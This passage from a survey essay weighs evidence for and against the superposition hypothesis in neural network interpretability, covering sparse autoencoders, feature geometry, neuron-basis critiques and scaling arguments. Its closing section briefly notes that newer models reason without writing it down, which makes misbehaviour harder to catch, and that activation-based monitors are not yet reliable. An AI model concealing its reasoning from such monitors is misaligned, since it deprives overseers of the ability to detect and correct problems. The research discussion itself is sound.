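Chanin and colleagues attribute hedging to correlation. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, by Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, argues that what matters is how often features occur together, even by chance. The paper shows that for a given average number of active elements (the rate), requiring every element to have a single meaning can never reduce the lowest achievable reconstruction error (the distortion), and often raises it.

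In the smallest case there are three on/off features, i, j and k, and only two elements. The dictionary can give j and k an element each and drop i. Or it can use one element for "i and j together" and the other for k. The first choice makes an error whenever i occurs, and the second whenever exactly one of i and j occurs. Merging is therefore better when

P(i and j) > P(j without i)

which means that i occurs on more than half of the inputs that contain j.

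Suppose all three features are independent and each occurs on 60% of inputs. Dropping i gives a loss of 0.6 and merging gives a loss of 0.48, so merging is better even though the features are uncorrelated. Now suppose i and j each occur on 1% of inputs and together on 0.4%, which is 40 times more often than chance. Dropping i gives a loss of 0.010 and merging gives a loss of 0.012, so merging is worse despite the strong correlation.

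The result depends on two simplifications. Each element writes a feature in full or not at all, which rules out the partial mixture f₁ + 0.24f₂, and the autoencoder has no offsets. In the independent example, an offset that always adds 0.6 of the missing feature would give a loss of 0.24, half the loss from merging. Chanin and colleagues saw something similar in their independent case, where the offset learned f₂ at a strength of 0.2, its average value. Real autoencoders have offsets, and once these account for the averages, mostly correlation remains. Co-occurrence is the better guide in the simplified model, but it has not replaced correlation as an explanation for trained dictionaries.

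### Features that are not sparse enough

Elhage and colleagues held the sparsity assumption more firmly than the others, and a mathematical analysis suggests that autoencoders depend on it heavily. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that a network stores features in antipodal pairs or polygons, as the 2022 toy networks did. They derive an optimal solution for an autoencoder without offsets or a sparsity penalty that uses the same weights for reading and writing. If W holds the network's feature directions, the autoencoder recovers the strengths

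ReLU(WᵀWf)

For example, if one feature has its own dimension and two others share a second dimension as an antipodal pair, true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears. With three features at 120° to one another and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, only the first is recovered, with a strength of 0.3. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature.

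In the antipodal example, the network's activation is the same as if the second feature had strength 0.2 and the third were absent. No method that uses only this activation could recover the true strengths, so this part of the limit comes from how the network stores its features.

Recovering the directions of features is easier than recovering their strengths on every input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were active at once, which is far from the extreme sparsity that Cui and colleagues require. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the directions, but three other widely used types found almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others,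 as in real text, the TopK autoencoder found 43% and the others 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones.

### Dictionary elements that are active much of the time

Trained dictionaries contain some elements that are far from sparse. Some researchers suspected that these were artefacts of training, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that the dense elements reflect something in the model's activations. They took the elements active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the subspace these span from the activations of layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. It learned very few dense elements. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse elements, dense ones appeared as before.

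Many dense elements come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Since an element's strength cannot be negative, an autoencoder needs two elements to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Each pair amounts to one feature that is almost always present and whose value carries the information.

Sun and colleagues identified the functions of some of these elements. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant at every position. Others promote words starting with a particular letter. One pair in layer 25 tracks how uncertain the model is about the next word, and removing the pair changed that uncertainty.

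A further group of elements, in the middle layers, seems to follow the current topic of a text. Sun and colleagues steered the model with these elements and asked a second language model which element's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs of elements that steered best, the second model's answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. These directions may have no fixed meaning, which would conflict with the basic idea of a feature direction as well as with sparsity.

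Dictionaries may also miss some dense structure. Shi and colleagues report that in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance falls towards about 19% as the dictionary grows. That limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionary sizes tested. Dense components could produce it, but so could curved features or errors in training.

### Scores that near-random directions can match

Researchers usually judge a dictionary on real activations by indirect scores, because they do not know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on what the dictionary has learned. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 elements on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three controls. One control kept the elements' output directions fixed at random values, and another fixed the weights that read the input. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the output directions move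 but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting point at 0.8 or more.

| Score | Trained autoencoder | Best-matching controls |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single element | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can predict when an element is active from a written description of it. People also accept explanations easily. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which annotators looked for a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. They found one for 80% of the model's units and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

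The controls are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to a direction that training moves it toward. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 reflects substantial learning. The fully frozen controls did clearly worse on two of the scores, explaining only 58–60% of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.63 on factual editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

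Mencattini and colleagues raise a separate doubt about automated interpretability. According to their theory, the least mixing a dictionary can achieve should not increase when it is allowed to use more elements and make larger errors. Among TopK autoencoders for Gemma, the interpretability score moved opposite to this prediction in 89% of the comparable pairs, versus the 50% expected from a random score. However, the theory describes the best possible dictionary under each set of limits, and trained dictionaries may fall short of it.

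Finding interpretable sparse elements with a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that a network stores sparse one-dimensional features, since the same method also finds sparse elements in data from a circle or two Gaussian clouds. Failures are also hard to interpret. The absorption example above involves no superposition, because it has two features in two dimensions, and Shi and colleagues conclude that such errors show a problem with the training objective and are not evidence against superposition.

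Trained dictionaries do outperform random ones on more demanding tests. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and others edited a few dictionary elements to try to control a known circuit, a small part of a model whose function researchers understand. A dictionary whose output directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse than a trained one.

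## Arguments over whether the superposition hypothesis is refined or undermined

The researchers who reported these findings disagree about what the superposition hypothesis should now say and whether it still explains enough to guide research, but few conclude that superposition is false. Some would widen the definition of a feature and keep the rest of the hypothesis. Others think the widened version still leaves out something essential.

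### Keeping the sum and dropping the single direction

Both Olah and Engels et al. want to keep the superposition hypothesis but let a feature occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction. Olah expects most interpretability work to carry over, and he writes in Anthropic's July 2024 update that the work might even get easier. The line-break study gives some support for the idea that it could get easier, since a single rotation of a curve replaced a large table of interactions between dictionary elements.

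This version still makes predictions:

- Editing one feature's subspace should leave the other features nearly unchanged.
- The state for a new combination of features should equal the sum of their separate contributions.
- Lengthening a feature's vector should make the feature stronger without changing its meaning.

The first prediction held for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where removing six dimensions damaged the model's line breaks and little else. The other two predictions have held up less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the curves for the mean and the spread of a distribution did not combine additively. Small recurrent networks stored an item's position in the length of its vector, and language models store cosines, which change meaning when scaled.

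Two of these exceptions disappear if researchers change what they count as a single feature. The mean and spread can count as one feature, and a cosine and sine can count as one circular feature whose angle encodes the value. The recurrent networks are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, but no one has found their scheme in a large language model.

### Why a list of directions is not yet an explanation

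In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Jake Mendel argues that superposition leaves out something more basic. He starts from the premise that people understand an activation space if they can describe it, using only concepts they understand, well enough for someone else to build a working substitute.

Under the superposition hypothesis, a description of a model's internal state would list perhaps 100 million features, each explained in words, and specify that the state is the sum of the active features' vectors and that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will do. Someone following it would give the seven days of the week unrelated directions, whereas real models place them around a circle in calendar order. Mendel therefore argues that the state built from this description would contain less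 information than the original and be less useful to later layers. He considers the days' order more important than their similarity or shared plane.

Listing the actual directions would not pass the test either. For 100 million features in 1,000 dimensions, the list would contain 100 billion numbers. Someone could use it to reproduce the activation space, but they could also do that with the model's own weights, and nobody regards a list of weights as an explanation. The list would not explain why the feature for Tuesday has the direction it does.

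Mendel suspects that such structure is common and that researchers noticed circles first because they are easy to see in two dimensions. As evidence, he points to maps of feature directions made with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map while keeping neighbours together. Features with related meanings form detailed patterns on these maps, which would look random if verbal descriptions of the features captured everything important.

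Josh Engels replied that his team's search did not suggest that interesting geometry is common, although the method might have missed some. He agreed that the 2022 picture of independent, nearly perpendicular directions was wrong. Another commenter doubted that people had found circles just because of where they happened to look, arguing that circles should turn up often because they are essentially the only nontrivial way to represent addition that wraps around.

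Mendel had allowed for a more sophisticated version of the hypothesis that also specifies the correlations between features. Critics in the discussion replied that this concedes the whole argument. A full table of dot products between directions fixes their arrangement except for a rotation or reflection of the whole space, so a hypothesis that takes this table as given is compatible with any arrangement. One commenter suggested a version that makes a stronger claim, in which the total interference on each feature matters but not which features cause it, and considered that version falsified. The ring of months supports that view, because January's direction overlaps most with those of its neighbours in the calendar.

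Later work partly answers Mendel. The correlations can come from text instead of from the model, and Karkada and colleagues used them to predict the order of the months in word embeddings. Mendel also doubted that a person could be said to understand a large correlation table, and a vocabulary of 25,000 words has about 312 million pairs. The seasonal theory replaces the relevant part of that table with one date per word and a single curve, which is much closer to an explanation. But it covers only words whose use varies with the season, and few other groups of features have a comparable theory.

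Mendel sees three possible outcomes: researchers may end up with a separate explanation for every shape, add a general theory of how features are arranged to superposition, or replace superposition altogether. He gives replacement a substantial probability and illustrates it with an imaginary space in which distance measures difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and about other boats. A clustering method would find both groups, but they would only be a consequence of how distance organises the space. If sparse autoencoders work like clustering, their success does not show that a network computes with the elements they find. Mendel adds that this possibility becomes less plausible as autoencoders improve, because any rival theory would have to explain their better results.

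Mendel's argument shows that the arrangement carries information, but not that the model uses it. He acknowledges that data contain far more structure than a model uses. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, reads the month from a circle and then adds ordinary numbers, so it does not use the order of the months on the circle to add. The character-count curve supports him better, because the comparison with the line width works only if the positions are in order.

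### The case against a complete catalogue of features

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted the weak claim that networks represent many properties as directions but questioned the strong claim that a network's entire computation consists of operations on such directions. If each direction also has one meaning that a person can understand, the strong claim implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model.

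Smith gives several reasons to doubt this. One is that a dictionary can always become finer without becoming more accurate. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with nine elements, one for each combination such as "red circle", needs only one active element per input instead of two. It reconstructs the activations perfectly but misses how the model composes colour and shape. In the extreme, a dictionary could have one element for every training example.

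Some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter does not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network might have a direction for such a variable, and researchers who label directions by looking at the texts that activate them would probably fail to interpret it.

Smith's most general objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might choose a legal move by consulting a mental picture of the board. But the player must then choose a move on the mental board, so at some point they must respond without consulting anything further. Similarly, a chess program may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. The program's choice can be read off, but the reason for it may not be stored in any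 variable. Smith does not expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses the example only to show that computation can be tacit.

A critic replied that current techniques cannot distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith answered that a mechanism would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but was hard to express in terms of directions, and gave the circular representations reported by Engels and colleagues as an example. That example refutes only the version of the hypothesis that requires one-dimensional features. The argument about tacit representation goes further than the circles do, because a curve that represents a quantity is still as explicit as a direction. Smith notes that adopting Olah's wider definition would change little. In a later review of the essay, Smith said it should have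 called the strong hypothesis wrong instead of possibly wrong.

### Shapes as the basic units

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* makes the strongest call for new units, proposing that interpretability should treat geometric objects, and not just directions, as basic. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue that distances between points carry meaning, whereas the linear representation hypothesis is mainly about directions. They also use this view to reinterpret failures of sparse autoencoders. For example, if an element covers only part of a curve, automated methods that describe elements one at a time will either fail to interpret it or give it a false interpretation.

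Bhalla and colleagues' mathematical model is less radical because it keeps the additive picture. In their model, superposition occurs when the dimensions of the objects' subspaces add up to more than m. If every object is a ray, the model reduces to the older hypothesis. Olah could accept nearly all of this, so the disagreement is mostly about which unit researchers should look for first. Bhalla and colleagues also say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, since no one has shown that real representations meet the strict mathematical definition.

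### What superposition still explains

None of these critics has a better explanation for how a layer could hold more recoverable features than it has dimensions. This is mathematically possible, and the toy networks do it, but direct evidence from trained language models is more limited. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gurnee and others (2023) on early layers, where single neurons responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. In one case, the sum of three neurons identified the compound almost perfectly. Gurnee and others interpreted this as superposition but did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons. The Gemma Scope team also warns that a dictionary of 30 million elements would not establish that there are 30 million features, because many probably overlap.

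Superposition may also help explain adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes chosen to make a network fail. A small change can activate many features whose directions each overlap slightly with the same readout, and the resulting interference adds up. According to Shi and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks on their synthetic classifiers closely followed the pattern of interference. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The experiments support the claim that superposition is sufficient to make such networks vulnerable, but leave open whether it is necessary and how much it contributes in larger networks.

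Shi and colleagues report an argument by Liu and others (2025) that superposition partly explains neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1, so its squared component along a random direction averages 1/m. If interference causes most of the loss, doubling the width m should therefore halve the loss. In the toy model, the loss did fall as 1/m. When the frequency of the i-th feature followed a steep enough power law, i^−α, the loss instead fell roughly as m^−2(α−1), so for α = 2, doubling the width cuts the loss to a quarter.

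Liu and others then compared the prediction with open language models. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and examined the final matrix, which has one direction per token and converts the model's state into a score for each token. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this matrix has about 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions. The fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the width-dependent part of the loss by about 47%, close to the predicted 50%.

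Shi and colleagues note that the comparison covers only the final matrix, not the layers in between, and that a matching exponent does not identify the cause. They suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

The argument depends on the average overlap between directions, not on random placement, so Mendel's objection does not directly undermine it. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m, which averages about 1/m per pair when d is much larger than m. A ring in a plane can reach this minimum as well as a random-looking arrangement can. The step from overlap to loss is more vulnerable because it treats interference as error, but in the example of the twelve months, interference supplied five sixths of the correct answer.

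### Are the neurons clean after all?

More recently, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the observation that superposition was meant to explain. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the classic polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the most famous of which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, had causes other than superposition. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the network's last layer to architectural problems and weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general conclusion as a working hypothesis.

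In language models, the relevant neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers, which sit between attention layers. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, describes these neurons as sparse, predictable and concisely describable. In one of its tests, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in selected MLP layers raised a model's loss by 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that this sparsity result comes from a single model and applies the same limit on loss to 23 others. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

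A neuron's effect on the output may be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it activates on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

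The 1% figure is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. If two independent features share a neuron and each occurs on 1% of inputs, both are present on only about 0.5% of the inputs that activate the neuron. Superposition relies on such collisions being rare, so a low rate is expected under the hypothesis. A better test is whether a neuron contributes unrelated concepts on *different* inputs.

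Neurons with distinct meanings would also not remove superposition from the rest of the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running state called the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 model has 36,864 MLP neurons, each writing in its own direction into a stream with 768 dimensions. If most of these neurons had a distinct meaning that later layers could read, the stream would hold far more features than dimensions. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where she thinks it would cause too much noise. She also doubts that the concept is very useful in practice.

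### Six levels of claim

Some of these disagreements are about different kinds of claim. Shi and colleagues distinguish six, and stress that one does not always imply another:

| Level | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder can use the layer's state to predict the feature better than a baseline that ignores it |
| Accessibility | A specified type of decoder recovers the feature to a set accuracy |
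| Identification | Researchers have found the feature's actual direction |
| Functional substitution | Replacing the state with its reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour |
| Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

A layer could hold more recoverable features than dimensions even if no one could find their directions, so the failures of sparse autoencoders do not refute the claim that it does. Shi and colleagues accept the experiments on weekday and month circles as causal evidence that the model uses the tested planes, but not that they identify the underlying features, so the result of the same intervention can be consistent with both one circular feature and seven separate ones.

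Smith argues that a catalogue of features would not be mechanistically faithful to the whole model, meaning it would not explain how the model computes. Someone can accept every successful probe and steering experiment and still agree. The proposal to make shapes the basic units of computation is also a claim about mechanistic faithfulness, but much of the evidence for it, such as steering along curves, concerns causal deployment.

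Mendel also requires an explanation to use concepts that people understand, so his demand does not fit on this scale. A complete table of feature directions could satisfy both identification and functional substitution and still fail his test.

### Can a flexible hypothesis still be wrong?

If researchers widen the meaning of "feature" after every counterexample, no observation can refute the hypothesis. Smith raised this worry in the discussion of the 2024 essay, noting that a vague hypothesis is hard to disprove and that people often rescue it by defining "feature" more vaguely.

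Olah thinks definitions should change as understanding improves, and he recommends Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*. The book follows a class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. It is better to find the step in the proof that fails for the frame, and state the formula only for solids where that step works, than to declare that the frame is not a proper solid, which protects the formula without explaining why the proof fails.

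Redefining features as subspaces rather than directions looks like the better response. The 2022 argument requires features to add together and interfere little, and they need not be one-dimensional to do either. The new definition also excludes some representations, such as those that store position in a vector's length.

But widening the hypothesis to include curved features removes one of its predictions. If a network has a fixed number of separate directions, a large enough dictionary should eventually find them all and stop improving. Smith knew of no evidence for this levelling-off, even in toy models. With curved features, a dictionary can keep improving by covering the curves more finely.

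The word networks of Prieto and colleagues show how easily a defender of the superposition hypothesis can redraw the boundaries between features. Engels and colleagues treat two properties as one feature only if their values depend on each other when both are present. If "January" and "February" both occur in a text, each has the value 1, so neither value gives any information about the other. They therefore count as separate features and should have nearly perpendicular directions, but the network places them close together on a ring. A defender can reply that the network's real feature is the time of year. In this experiment, that reply clearly changes what counts as a feature, because the researchers chose the words as features in advance. In a language model, nobody knows the features in advance, so a defender can always make this reply.

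Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying the features, or at least their expected geometry, before looking at the model. Storan and colleagues did this for Bach's chords, so the result could have contradicted their prediction. Modell and colleagues instead chose their scale for years in GPT-2 after seeing the first result. The wider hypothesis is falsifiable when researchers combine it with a theory of which shapes to expect, but much less so on its own.

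### Changes in research priorities

The disagreements lead to different research plans. If Olah is right, researchers can keep using dictionaries and probes and adapt them to subspaces. Mendel recommends studying networks whose true structure is known, such as ones trained to imitate a logical circuit, and checking whether autoencoders recover it. Smith advises against plans that start by finding every feature and expect safety to follow easily, though searching for particular worrying representations can still work. Cammarata would go back to studying neurons and circuits without first training a second model to untangle them.

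The largest teams have meanwhile moved away from seeking complete explanations of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Smith and Engels co-wrote with others on Google DeepMind's team, describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, using empirical feedback to measure progress.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Its main aim had been to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools, although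 the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change in priorities. Researchers need to investigate cases where models behaved badly, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their output. These reasons would apply even if every feature were a single sparse direction, so the change is not evidence that the superposition hypothesis has failed.
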